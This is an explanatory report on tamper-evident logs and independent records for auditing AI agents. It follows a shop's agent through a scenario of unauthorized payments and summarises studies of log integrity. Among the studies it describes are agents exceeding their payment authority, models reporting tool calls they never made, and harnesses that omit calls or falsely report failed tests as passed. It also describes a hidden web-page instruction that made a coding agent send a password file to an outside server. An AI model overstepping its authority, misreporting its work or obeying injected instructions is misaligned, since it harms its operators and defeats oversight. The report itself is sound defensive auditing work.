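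*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several of these options. The table combines the paper's ratings with an assessment of locked storage, which the paper does not rate separately.

| Anchor | An outsider has to trust | Cost per event | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked storage | Whoever controls the storage | Not rated | Anyone with access to the storage |
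| Transparency log | The operator of that log | Low | Anyone with the proof |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Low | Anyone with the authority's certificate |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available | Medium | Anyone with the proof |

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with locked storage is enough for internal audits. They think a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for two organisations that already agree on an auditor. They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party.

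That advantage is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests. An outsider still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the operator has to publish this separately. Otherwise the operator could anchor two versions of the log from two accounts and later disclose only the convenient one. The study also tested only the blockchain, so the comparison is based on an analysis of the designs.

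Brömme warns that an append-only log within the operator's own systems still requires trusting the operator. Locked storage under the shop owner's account protects the owner against an intruder who can't override the lock, but a bank that suspects the owner would want the copy kept elsewhere. For a small shop, emailing the latest hash and entry count to an accountant every day may be enough. This leaves up to a day of entries exposed, but the owner could shorten that period by automating the emails.

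### Two systems built for agents

Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python that combines a chain, a Merkle tree and a blockchain anchor. Each event records the proposed tool call, the rules applied to it, any human approval, what actually ran and its effects. It also records which sources the agent had read, which code was running and who delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning.

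In the main configuration, the system builds a tree after every 100 events and computes the hash Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where *Mₜ* is the root of the new tree and *Rₜ₋₁* is the result for the previous batch. It sends Rₜ and a link to the previous anchor to the blockchain, but no part of the events. If somebody removes a whole batch, the recomputed hash for the next batch no longer matches the one on the blockchain.

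Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost on generated runs of up to 10,000 tool calls.

| | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Slowest 1% of events | 31 microseconds or more | 30 milliseconds or more |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The paper's summary presents about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as the added overhead, but these are totals, of which the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slow events are those that close a batch, when the recorder also prepares and signs the blockchain transaction, though it could do this in the background. Even the full 47.6 microseconds is only about 0.03% of the 142 milliseconds that the payment in Sharif's sample entry took. The same speed helps someone who wants to rebuild a chain, because at 47.6 microseconds per entry, rehashing the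 roughly 250,000 entries in the shop's 90-day window would take about 12 seconds.

The cost of anchoring depends almost entirely on the network. The researchers ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure the computation each anchor needs, then applied assumed fees. An anchor would cost about $6.89 on the main Ethereum blockchain and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the shop anchored every 10 minutes, an eight-hour day would take 48 anchors and cost about $330 on the main chain or 11 cents on the cheaper one. Because fees change, the ratio between the two costs is more informative than either amount.

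To test detection, the researchers altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions for each type of change. The table shows how many of the ten alterations each configuration detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletion | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped order | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

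None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The chain alone missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the recorder had stored a hash of every event when it closed the batch.

These results confirm that the software works as designed, but only against a fairly careless attacker. The edits evidently left the other stored hashes unchanged, since someone who rebuilt the chain and the tree would have passed every check except the anchor. The last row is therefore the most relevant to a dispute with an operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether an intruder has cut off the end of the log requires a copy on another machine, and that the anchor can't restore a lost event, only show that some log with that hash existed.

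There is less evidence about aiAuthZ, Kodathala's gateway. Its chain covers login results as well as decisions about tool calls. The gateway can report the latest hash for an operator to anchor, but doesn't anchor it itself. Kodathala states that without an outside anchor, someone with privileged access could rewrite the whole table undetected. All 58 of the software's unit tests passed, including tests of edits and deletions in the chain. Kodathala doesn't report a detection rate or a separate time for the chain.

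### When a chain breaks by accident

A failed check shows that the stored bytes differ from those the harness hashed, but not who changed them or why. Some causes are harmless, and Brömme describes a case where two systems write the same event in different formats and get different hashes. The other signs in the table follow from how a chain works, and an investigator should treat them as leads.

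| Cause | Likely signs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash while writing | One incomplete entry, or a chain that starts again from zero | Compare the break with restart times in the operating system's log |
| Two programs writing at once | Two entries with the same number or previous hash | Check whether two tool calls overlapped |
| Migration or new format | Many entries fail together, often with the same field changed | Convert the entries back to the old format and recompute the hashes |
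| Deliberate change | One or a few entries fail, and no earlier format gives the stored hash | Compare the entries with a backup made before the suspected change |

Converting the records back to their old format is the clearest way to tell whether a migration changed only their format. Suppose a new database stores every amount with two decimal places, so that 5000 becomes 5000.00. Every payment entry would then fail its hash check. If removing the decimals reproduces the old hashes, and these chain to a hash that the accountant holds, the payments are the same as before the migration. An altered amount would still fail after the conversion.

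Operators can prevent some of these breaks. Agent Flight Recorder sends all entries through a single writer, even when tool calls run at the same time. It also uses a format with strict rules for numbers and field order, because ordinary JSON, the text format many logs use, lets programs write the same content in several ways. Before a migration, the operator should anchor the old log, keep a copy, and record in the new log where the old one ended.

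An innocent explanation also needs evidence from outside the log, because someone could cause a crash or schedule a migration to hide a change. A cloud provider's record of a restart is better evidence than a note the operator added to the log afterwards.

The rest of a log is still useful when one entry is broken. If someone changed only the amount in entry 502 and left its old hash in place, entry 503 still links correctly to that hash. The investigator can follow the remaining links to the anchor and confirm every other entry, which leaves only the content of entry 502 in doubt.

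### Erasing personal data from a chained log

Logs contain names, payment recipients and documents that a law or a customer may require the operator to erase. If an entry's hash is computed directly from this data, nobody can verify the entry after the data is deleted. Sharif's format has this problem because it includes payment details in the hashed event, and the draft acknowledges that erasure may partly destroy the integrity of the chain.

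aiAuthZ avoids this by storing the sensitive content separately in encrypted form. The chain covers a hash of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The row and its hash stay, so the chain still verifies, and an investigator can tell a recorded erasure from an unexplained gap.

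Agent Flight Recorder can erase content by destroying the key that decrypts it, which also makes any encrypted backups unreadable. Each event has its own key, derived from a key shared by the batch, so anyone with the batch key can recompute an event's key after it is destroyed. To erase an event's content, the operator therefore also has to destroy or replace the batch key, after saving the keys of the events that should remain readable.

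The same arrangement lets the operator give an auditor the keys to only some events, for example three out of a thousand. The auditor can check each decrypted event against the anchored root but cannot read the others. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, however, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

If the remaining hash covers only a recipient's name, anyone can try to recover the name by testing likely names against the hash, just as the shop can with its supplier list. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and erasing that value along with the name, prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

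Erasure also limits what an investigator can check later. Once a payment's recipient is erased, nobody can compare that recipient with the supplier list, even if the chain proves that the entry existed. The shop should check each payment against its grant before the retention period ends and add the result to the chain. It should also suspend erasure of entries under investigation, as far as the law allows.

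## Checking times and the order of events

A grant covers a payment only if somebody approved it before the agent paid. The approval and the payment usually appear in logs that use different clocks, so an investigator has to work out what each recorded time means and how far off it could be.

### What a timestamp records

A log entry can have up to four timestamps from different sources. The table shows them for the first $5,000 call of 12 March, assuming the harness logged it at 14:02:03.

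| Time | What it marks | Who supplies it | First $5,000 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event time | The action | The harness, from its own clock | 14:02:03 |
| Write time | The entry's arrival in the log | The program that keeps the log | 14:02:04 |
| Receipt time | The entry's arrival at another system | That system, from its own clock | 14:02:06 |
| Certified time | A signature on the entry's hash | An outside authority | 14:10:00 |

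Many logs keep only one of these times. Sharif's format has only a field for the event time. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, part of an open standard for telemetry, has one field for the time at the source and another for the time the collection system observed the event. But when OpenTelemetry's own software creates an entry, it typically gives both fields the same value, so two matching times may come from a single clock reading.

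A log file's modification date is weaker evidence, because ordinary software can change it. *Trouble With Time* (2026), a study of the dates in malware files, cites the malicious program UPSTYLE, which restored the original timestamps after it had acted.

A certified time is harder to dispute. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies how to get one. The requester sends only a hash of the log entry to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a unique serial number. The baseline policy in *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) requires the time to be accurate to within one second. The token proves only that the entry existed by that time, and the harness may have written it much earlier.

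Certified times are particularly useful after someone steals a signing key, because the thief can give false entries earlier dates. If the operator revokes the harness's key on 14 March and the genuine entries have tokens from 12 March, the investigator can tell that they were signed before the revocation. Someone who steals the authority's key could also backdate tokens. As precautions, Adams and colleagues suggest keeping a record of every token the authority issues and getting tokens from two authorities.

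### Clock error and the 300-second window

Computer clocks drift, and most computers correct theirs by contacting a time server. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. Clocks may be more accurate now, but an operator who claims an accuracy of one second should have records to support it.

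The best record is usually the synchronisation program's log, which can show when it corrected the clock and by how much. An investigator needs the corrections before and after the disputed event because the clock may have drifted or somebody may have changed it in between. Heinzl and Nissl note that an attacker can also shift a clock by attacking its time synchronisation, without taking over the computer. They found no stated limit on clock error in current detectors that trace how programs and files on a computer affect each other.

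Sharif's draft requires the program that analyses events to reject any whose timestamp is too far from its arrival time, and recommends a limit of 300 seconds in either direction. This prevents an attacker from passing off yesterday's events as new. The limit can't establish the order of events, because an intruder could still shift an event's timestamp by almost five minutes, and the shop's whole burst took 30 seconds.

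The window can also exclude genuine evidence. If the harness's clock is six minutes slow, the analysis program will reject every event from the harness. An attacker could also get entries rejected by holding them back for six minutes. The draft allows a separate procedure for late events but doesn't define it. An operator should therefore store rejected events with their receipt times.

### Order across two clocks

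Timestamps from two clocks show that event *a* came before event *b* only if the gap between them exceeds the sum of both error bounds:

> t(b) − t(a) > δ(a) + δ(b)

Here *t* is the recorded time and *δ* is the largest possible error of the clock that supplied it, including rounding. Suppose a server records a grant at 14:02:00 and the harness records a payment at 14:02:03.

| | Clocks good to one second | Clocks good to two seconds |
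|---|---|---|
| Possible time of the grant | 14:01:59 to 14:02:01 | 14:01:58 to 14:02:02 |
| Possible time of the payment | 14:02:02 to 14:02:04 | 14:02:01 to 14:02:05 |
| Order | Grant first | Undecided |

With the less accurate clocks, the payment could have come first, at 14:02:01, and the grant a second later. These two times therefore don't show whether the payment was authorized. The same rule applies when checking whether a payment came before or after a revocation.

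Adams and colleagues give this rule for time-stamping tokens, with one exception. If an authority marks its tokens as ordered, anyone can sort them by time, however close together they are.

In Zhao's example of an approved email, the server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent recorded sending the email, and the gateway recorded the delivery one second after that. If all three clocks are accurate to within one second, the approval came before the sending. The one-second gap between sending and delivery is too short to establish their order from the timestamps, but the sending must have come first because the gateway couldn't have delivered the email before receiving it.

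Entries from a single clock are easier to order because a constant error affects them all equally. If the harness's clock is an hour slow all day, the payments still appear in the right order. In Sharif's whole-second format, two calls in the same second get the same timestamp, so the investigator has to use their sequence numbers to order them.

An investigator can often estimate the difference between two clocks more precisely by finding an exchange that both systems recorded. Suppose the harness sends a request at 14:02:03.000 and gets the reply 142 milliseconds later, while the payment service records receiving the request at 14:02:11.070. The service must have received it during those 142 milliseconds, so its clock was between 7.928 and 8.070 seconds ahead of the harness's. If the investigator subtracts the midpoint, 7.999 seconds, from the service's times, nearby events on the two clocks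 can be compared to within about 0.07 seconds, even if neither clock was right. This requires times recorded in milliseconds and an exchange close in time to the disputed event.

### Order without clocks

An entry that contains an unpredictable value from another record must be newer than that value. The time-stamping protocol uses this principle for requesters who have no reliable clock. The requester includes a large random number in the request, and the authority repeats it in the signed reply, so a reply with the right number can't be an old one that somebody saved and sent again. Somebody could still delay the reply, so Adams and colleagues recommend treating slow replies with suspicion.

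A hash chain also shows the order of events. Entry 503 of the shop's log contains the hash of entry 502, so the harness must have written 502 first. If the harness also includes in entry 503 a random number that an outside service published at 14:00, and an anchor covers the entry at 14:10, the harness wrote the entry between those times, even if its own clock is wrong.

The value must be hard to guess. The agent's entry for Zhao's approved email includes the grant number, g-5531. If the server numbers its grants in sequence, someone could have guessed that number and written it before the grant existed. A long random number or a hash of the grant would prevent this.

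The method establishes the order of records, which may differ from the order of the actions they describe. An agent could make a payment, then get the grant, then write an entry for the payment that contains the grant's hash. The evidence is better if the payment request itself includes the hash and the payment service records it. If neither of two records contains anything from the other, their order is unknown unless the clocks or a third record can establish it. Brömme adds that links between entries help reconstruct how events depended on each other, but don't prove that one caused the next.

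### The grant dated 14:02:00

Suppose a software company runs both the shop's agent and its authorization server. After the owner complains about the 15 payments, the company produces a grant dated 12 March, 14:02:00, that allows payments of up to $5,000 to the new recipient by the new route. If that date is correct, the grant was issued three seconds before the first payment and covers all 15.

The grant is entry 884 in the server's log. Every ten minutes, the server sends the number and hash of its newest entry to the shop's accountant, as an anchor. The 14:10 anchor is for entry 880, and its hash still matches the log. The server therefore wrote entry 884 after 14:10, more than seven minutes after the last payment call. If the 14:20 anchor covers entry 884, the server wrote it between 14:10 and 14:20.

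This conclusion depends on the server always anchoring its newest entry. If it anchors only complete batches, entries 881 to 884 could have existed at 14:10 and been waiting for the next batch. The investigator has to check how the anchoring program chooses its last entry.

A slow clock would affect the neighbouring entries too. If entry 880 is stamped 14:09:52 and entry 885 is stamped 14:11:20, the clock was probably working normally.

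Delayed writing is a more plausible innocent explanation. The server may have recorded the approval at 14:02:00 but kept the entry in a queue until after 14:10 because its database was unavailable. The event time would be correct and only the write time late. Records elsewhere would differ depending on which of the two explanations is true.

| Record | If the server wrote the entry late | If somebody backdated the grant |
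|---|---|---|
| Payment service's hash of the access token | May match a token with the new limits | Matches no token with the new limits |
| Phone notification service's log | An approval request to the owner before 14:02:00 | Probably no such request |
| Entries 881 to 883 | Probably late as well | Probably normal times |
| Server's queue and error logs | A fault between 14:02 and 14:10 | Probably no fault |

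The payment service's record is the best test. Suppose the service stored a hash of the access token it received with the first payment. If the company can produce a token that has this hash and contains the new limits, those limits existed before the payment arrived. A matching token number would not be enough, because the company could have copied the number into entry 884 afterwards. If the hash belongs to a token for the old grant, the agent did not use the new grant for this payment, although the new grant could already have existed.

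The notification service's log, if complete, is also useful because it would show whether anybody asked the owner to approve the grant. The other two records are weaker evidence because the company controls them. If the outside records no longer exist, the investigator can still report that the server logged the grant after the payments, but not whether the approval came before them.

A faster forger might have escaped detection. If somebody had added the grant to the log at 14:05, the 14:10 anchor would have covered it without showing that it was three minutes too late. To establish the order of two events three seconds apart, the server would need to get a certified time for each grant before issuing the access token, or the payment request would need to include the grant's hash.

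If the server's log had passed through a check like Sharif's, the 300-second window would have rejected entry 884 on arrival because the entry was at least eight minutes old. The check would also have rejected a genuine entry that a slow queue had delayed by more than 300 seconds.

### Looking for times that don't fit

An investigator without an anchor or second log can still look for inconsistent times, but an ordinary fault can also cause a positive result in each of the usual tests.

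| Test | What it may indicate | Ordinary faults with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Time runs backwards | Somebody inserted an entry later | Clock correction, delayed writing, or local time when summer time ends |
| Impossible duration, such as a reply before its request | Somebody invented an entry | Times from two clocks, or a clock correction during the call |
| Gap in the times or numbers | Somebody deleted entries | An idle agent, a restart, or a failed write that used up a number |
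| Duplicate entry or number | Somebody replayed an old event | A retry after a lost confirmation, or a restored backup |
| Identical intervals | A script generated the entries | A scheduled task, a rate limit or a retry timer |

Sharif's draft requires alerts for gaps and for sequence numbers that run backwards, and requires log collectors to reject duplicates. It also requires every event to contain a nonce, a value used only once, to prevent replays between systems. Its list of mandatory fields doesn't include a nonce, although the random event identifier could probably serve as one.

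Restoring a virtual machine can cause several of these signs at once. *Trouble With Time* describes virtual machines that start from the same old time whenever somebody restores them. If this happened to the shop's harness, its times would jump backwards and its sequence numbers might repeat. The cloud provider's record of the restoration would help confirm this explanation.

A false log can also pass every test, because forged times can be consistent with each other, as Heinzl and Nissl point out. If the software company had rebuilt its whole log with the grant in the right place, the times would be in order with no gaps, and only the accountant's anchor would reveal the change.

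A positive result needs to be checked against a second record. If the 15 calls in the shop's burst are exactly two seconds apart, a script may have written the log entries, but a harness that waits two seconds before each retry would produce the same pattern. The harness's retry settings for that day would show whether it normally waits that long, and the payment service's log would show whether it received 15 requests.

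## Finding what the log leaves out or invents

The payment service that handled the burst of 12 March keeps its own ledger, and the shop owner gets a copy. The ledger lists 16 payments of $5,000 to the new recipient, but the agent's log has only 15. The log's hash chain is valid and matches the hash the accountant received at 14:10, so nobody has altered the log since then.

The valid chain establishes only the log's integrity, because it can't expose an event that the harness omitted or invented when it wrote the log. The extra payment raises the question of whether the log is complete. Zhao proves that records written only by the agent's side can never show that every action complied with a policy.

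A second record can reveal both missing and invented entries in an agent's log if a separate system keeps that record and the agent's actions can't take effect without passing through that system. A payment service's ledger meets both conditions. A backup of the agent's log doesn't, because it has the same errors as the original.

The owner has to look up each ledger payment in the log to find omissions, and each log entry in the ledger to find inventions. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if the harness had omitted one payment and invented another, both records would still list 16 payments.

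### Logs with a single writer

Dai and colleagues found no second record of this kind in any of the 16 agent frameworks they examined. They also graded how well each framework preserves its own session record. Fourteen keep no lasting record, or they rewrite or delete it in normal operation, while the other two only add to theirs. The researchers needed public source code, so they left out closed products such as Claude Code.

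A harness can omit events without anyone intending to deceive. In 28 unmodified runs of SWE-agent, driven by the model GPT-5.5, the saved logs lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The gaps affected 19 of the runs. In 21 cases the model had requested several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and in 14 it had used an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The harness reported these problems to the model but logged neither the calls nor the rejections. The other two omissions are unexplained.

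Since SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, its logs may not have missed any action that took effect. But an investigator often needs to know what an agent tried to do. If the shop's harness worked this way, it could refuse a forbidden payment without recording the attempt. Across 365 unmodified runs, Dai and colleagues found 33 logs, 31 of them from SWE-agent, with gaps or mislabelled entries that could mislead a reader.

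More careful logging by the harness helps with a different problem, false claims by the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for each tool call and compares the receipts with the model's claims. This can expose a model that reports a call it never made, or five results when the tool returned three. The receipts can't expose the harness's own omissions, because the harness issues them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes detailed records of what enters and leaves an agent's memory, but it explicitly doesn't cover cases where the harness is compromised or an operator can rewrite the records.

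### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether models and people could spot a false log. They used 115 pairs of logs, each made up of a genuine log and a copy in which a script had removed, changed or invented a message. Three models and a panel of 20 volunteers judged the logs one at a time. Three volunteers judged each log, and the panel's verdict was the majority view.

| Reader | Altered logs noticed | Genuine logs wrongly flagged |
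|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 36.5% | 9.6% |

Gemini noticed the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine logs. If one log in 100 were altered, about 2% of Gemini's alarms would be correct, compared with 9% of Claude's. The researchers had revised the script to make the alterations hard to spot, until Claude, shown both copies, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so cruder alterations would probably be easier to notice.

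Using the logs, the same models correctly named the fault in the agent's work in 74% to 91% of cases. They were much worse at judging how well the logs supported their answers. Gemini classed 96% of the passages it cited as backed by more than the agent's own words, but under the study's rules only 41% were.

The wording of the question also matters. In 14 of the false-log runs described earlier, the harness had added a sentence claiming that every test had passed. When the researchers asked Claude what had happened, it quoted this sentence as the agent's report every time. When they asked whether the log was faithful, it identified the sentence as suspicious in all 14. The direct question didn't help with omissions, which may leave no sign in the log. Claude called 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

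### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose a second writer that records events at two points the harness can't avoid, its calls to the model and its actions on files and programs. The method works as follows:

1. A logging program sits between the harness and the model and stores every request and reply in an outside ledger.
2. Another recorder adds every program the harness starts and every file it changes.
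3. A third program copies the harness's own log as it grows, so a comparison with the copy exposes any later edit.
4. After the run, a script splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one reply from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
5. The first check looks up each unit from the ledger's model traffic in the harness's log. A unit with no match is an omission.
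6. The second check looks up each unit of the log in the ledger. A unit with no match is an invention or a changed message.
7. The script sets aside mismatches covered by a short list of exemptions and reports the rest.

The second check requires each unit to match a single ledger row, because otherwise somebody could assemble a false message from pieces of several genuine ones. The ledger is hash-chained and has outside timestamps. The account that writes to it can add rows but can't change or delete them.

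The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately logs but never sends to the model. The most common case is the last tool output of a run, which is missing from the ledger's model traffic because the harness doesn't send it back once the run has ended. One harness, cline, also shortens some long outputs before sending them but logs the full version.

Each exemption depends on an entry's position or format, never on its wording. The researchers first drafted a rule that exempted messages containing certain error texts, but dropped it because a forger could copy those texts into a false entry.

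The shop would also need exemptions for payments that the harness blocked before sending, because these would appear in the agent's log but not in the payment service's ledger. Exempting every entry marked "blocked" would be unwise, because the harness itself writes that mark. If a separate gateway decides whether to block a payment, the owner can look for the refusal in the gateway's record instead.

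### How well the two checks worked

The harness's own hash chain stayed valid in all 28 runs with a false log, but the two checks found every omission and invention. The researchers knew what to look for in these runs, though, so two later tests are more informative. In both, the checks read one log at a time, without a genuine copy for comparison.

| | Held-out logs | Logs made after fixing all the rules |
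|---|---|---|
| Model driving the agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| Harnesses | 5 | 3 |
| Invented messages found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Changed messages found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Omitted messages found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Clean logs flagged by the second check | 37 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The 37 false alarms came from using only the exemptions that the researchers had named before reading the held-out logs. Adding exemptions afterwards reduced the number to one. The unsent final output caused most of the 37, and the researchers had anticipated it for one harness but not for two others.

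For the second test, Dai and colleagues finalized every rule and exemption before the first run, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The result of zero applies only to the check for invented and changed messages. The check for omissions found real gaps in 15 of the 84 clean logs, all 15 from SWE-agent.

A check that never flags anything would also flag no clean logs. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean logs from the two tests with ledgers from different tasks, and the second check flagged all 199.

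Even so, zero false alarms in 84 logs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, or higher if the runs resemble each other. The researchers also already knew the formats of the three harnesses in the second test, because all three had appeared in the first. An investigator working with an unfamiliar harness should expect a rate closer to the 37 false alarms in 115 until someone works out what that harness legitimately logs on its own.

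Two more harnesses were later tested under the same fixed rules. The second check flagged none of their 56 clean logs, and the two checks together found 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those 52 detections depended on a correction made to the scoring script after the results were known, because the script couldn't properly read one harness's database export. In an adversarial test, a model with access to the rules found a weakness in the checks. A revised version then withstood a second round of testing.

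### When the harness also misleads the model

A ledger of model traffic shows what the harness sent the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing a harness to report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the harness's log. The ledger and the log then contained the same false result.

The recorder on the environment side caught the difference between the log and the actual results by recording exit codes. A program returns an exit code to the operating system when it finishes, usually zero for success and another number for failure. The harness had a failed result to falsify in 11 of 14 runs, and the recorded exit code contradicted the log in all 11. The same check raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

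More evidence doesn't always help a reader who treats all of it alike. In two of the runs, the fault was still unfixed at the end. Claude correctly reported this from the harness's log, but when it also received the ledger, it concluded that the agent had fixed the fault in both. Two runs are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show why the comparison should check the exit code directly instead of leaving a model to weigh the records.

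For the shop, the equivalent would be a harness that sends the model a success message for a payment that the payment service had refused. The ledger of model traffic would contain both the model's request and the harness's reply, but only records from the payment service or a bank could show that no money moved.

### Who controls the second record

Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator was honest. An operator who administers the ledger could remove its protections and rewrite it to agree with a false log. But the model provider may keep its own copy of each call. They retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs. Every copy was identical to the ledger's version, and the checks gave the same results with either.

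This depends on what the provider stores and for how long. The researchers fetched the copies within 24 hours. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls. An owner who suspects the operator should therefore immediately ask the provider to preserve its records.

The ledger also has to cover every route an agent can use to reach the network. During the 84 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging program, and no connection succeeded by another path. Most deployed agents have much wider access. If an agent can connect directly to a payment service, payments made over that connection will not appear in the ledger.

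All the tests used coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, with five harnesses and one operator. An agent that works for weeks may shorten its own history, restart or pass tasks to other agents, and each of these could create new mismatches. By design, the checks also don't examine the prompts a harness writes, and they have only the exit code for a run's final output.

The logging program added little work for the computer, typically about a millisecond per model call. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's logs, but the researchers' implementation used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program saved every rewrite.

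### The sixteenth payment

The owner matches payments on the correlation identifier, then checks that the recipient and amount agree. All 15 entries in the agent's log match a payment in the service's ledger, so those payments happened. The ledger's remaining payment, which is missing from the log, also went to the new recipient, bringing the total to $80,000.

The ledger records the extra payment at 14:02:41. If the service's clock is eight seconds ahead, as in the earlier clock comparison, the payment arrived at 14:02:33 by the harness's clock. If the logged calls are exactly two seconds apart, the last of them was at 14:02:31. The extra payment would have come two seconds later, so it looks like the next step in the same sequence, but several causes could produce that pattern.

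| Possible explanation | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The harness sent the payment but failed to log it | The model provider's copy of a sixteenth payment call, or a crash in the operating system's log |
| Somebody deleted the entry before the 14:10 anchor | A copy of the log from before the deletion |
| The harness's network software repeated a request after losing the reply | Two payments in the ledger with the same correlation identifier |
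| The agent paid by a path the harness doesn't log, such as a script | A record of the programs and connections on the agent's machine |
| A person or another program used the agent's account | The sign-in, network address and client identifier at the payment service |
| The payment service carried out or listed one request twice | The shop's bank statement and the recipient's bank |

The provider's copies would narrow this down most quickly. If they show that the model requested 16 payments, the harness probably carried out the last one without logging it, or somebody deleted the entry. If they show 15 requests, the extra payment had another cause, such as a repeated request or another user of the account.

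The bank statement is worth checking even if the provider's copies look conclusive, because a second record can also be wrong. For example, the service's ledger might contain a duplicate line, in which case only $75,000 left the account. If the bank shows 16 transfers, the sixteenth payment did happen, regardless of who made it.

The owner can't attribute the payment to the agent until one of these records identifies the sender. Zhao likewise leaves open who sent the unexplained fourth email in the invented firm until the mail gateway's client identifier or another record identifies the sender. The shop's grant doesn't allow a $5,000 payment, but this payment counts as the sixteenth time the agent exceeded its authority only if the agent was responsible for it.

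If a logged call has no counterpart in the ledger, the harness may have logged a call that never happened, or the payment service may have refused the request or still be processing it. The owner should therefore ask the service for refused and pending requests as well as completed payments. Both exports should extend somewhat beyond the disputed period, in case one system recorded a payment just before midnight and the other just after.

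### Where to put an independent record

The best place for a second record is the last system an action must pass through before it takes effect. Zhao recommends identifying such a system for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing its records with the agent's, not only after an incident. The table lists suggested places for four common types of action.

| Action | Place for the second record | What it can miss |
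|---|---|---|
| Email | The mail gateway | Messages from a private webmail account |
| Payments | The payment service's ledger, checked against the bank | Payments through a service the owner doesn't know about |
| Code | The code-hosting service for changes, and the operating system for commands | Commands run on another machine |
| Databases | The database server's audit log | Queries to a copy of the data elsewhere |

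An outside company already records payments. Mail gateways and databases often belong to the same organisation as the agent. In that case, a different team should control the record, or the server should immediately send a copy outside the organisation. If one company runs both the gateway and the agent, the gateway gives a customer little protection against that company.

Code is harder to cover because an agent can start programs that its harness doesn't track. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records activity at the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files or network connections. It follows every program the agent starts and links these events to the model's messages. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the web page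 to the outgoing connection, reducing 521 events to 37.

That was a single demonstration, and the study doesn't report a detection rate. Across three coding tasks, the recorder slowed the work by 0.4% to 4.9%. Because it runs on the agent's machine, an administrator could turn it off, and its records should go to another machine as they are written.

The second record also has to contain enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. A database server could record the query, the account and the number of rows returned, which would usually reveal an unauthorized export without storing a second copy of the data.

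### Signed receipts from the services an agent uses

An owner whose agent calls many services would have to collect records from each of them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a common format called Sello. Each service that receives a call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The token issuer signs the agent's authorization token, which contains the owner's public encryption key, so the agent can't substitute another key. The owner finds the receipts by searching the log for a hash of the token.

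With this system, the payment service would have published a sixteenth receipt even if the harness had logged nothing. But the receipt contains only the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of the request and reply. If the harness has lost its record, the owner can't read the recipient or amount from the hash. The owner could check whether the sixteenth request matched the other 15, but only if it didn't contain a unique number. Sello lets a service add other fields, and for payments these should include the recipient and amount.

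The owner could also miss a payment made with a different token, because the search would not find its receipt. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator to issue false receipts, and that services currently have no reason to issue them. The design could work well for a company that can require receipts in its contracts, but a small shop will probably have to rely on ordinary ledgers and bank statements.

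### The cost in privacy

Every independent record exposes the agent's work to another system. The ledger that Dai and colleagues propose stores each message between harness and model in full. For the shop, that would include invoices, bank details and correspondence with suppliers. The recorder by Zheng and colleagues reads messages to the model before encryption and after decryption. Anyone who can open these records may learn more from them than from the agent's own log.

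Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide whether an action complied with the policy. The shop can run its check without the text of the invoices, and a mail gateway can store an attachment's hash instead of the attachment. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which can't be tested against a list of likely values without the key. They also suggest encrypted or restricted storage for any full text that a reviewer might need.

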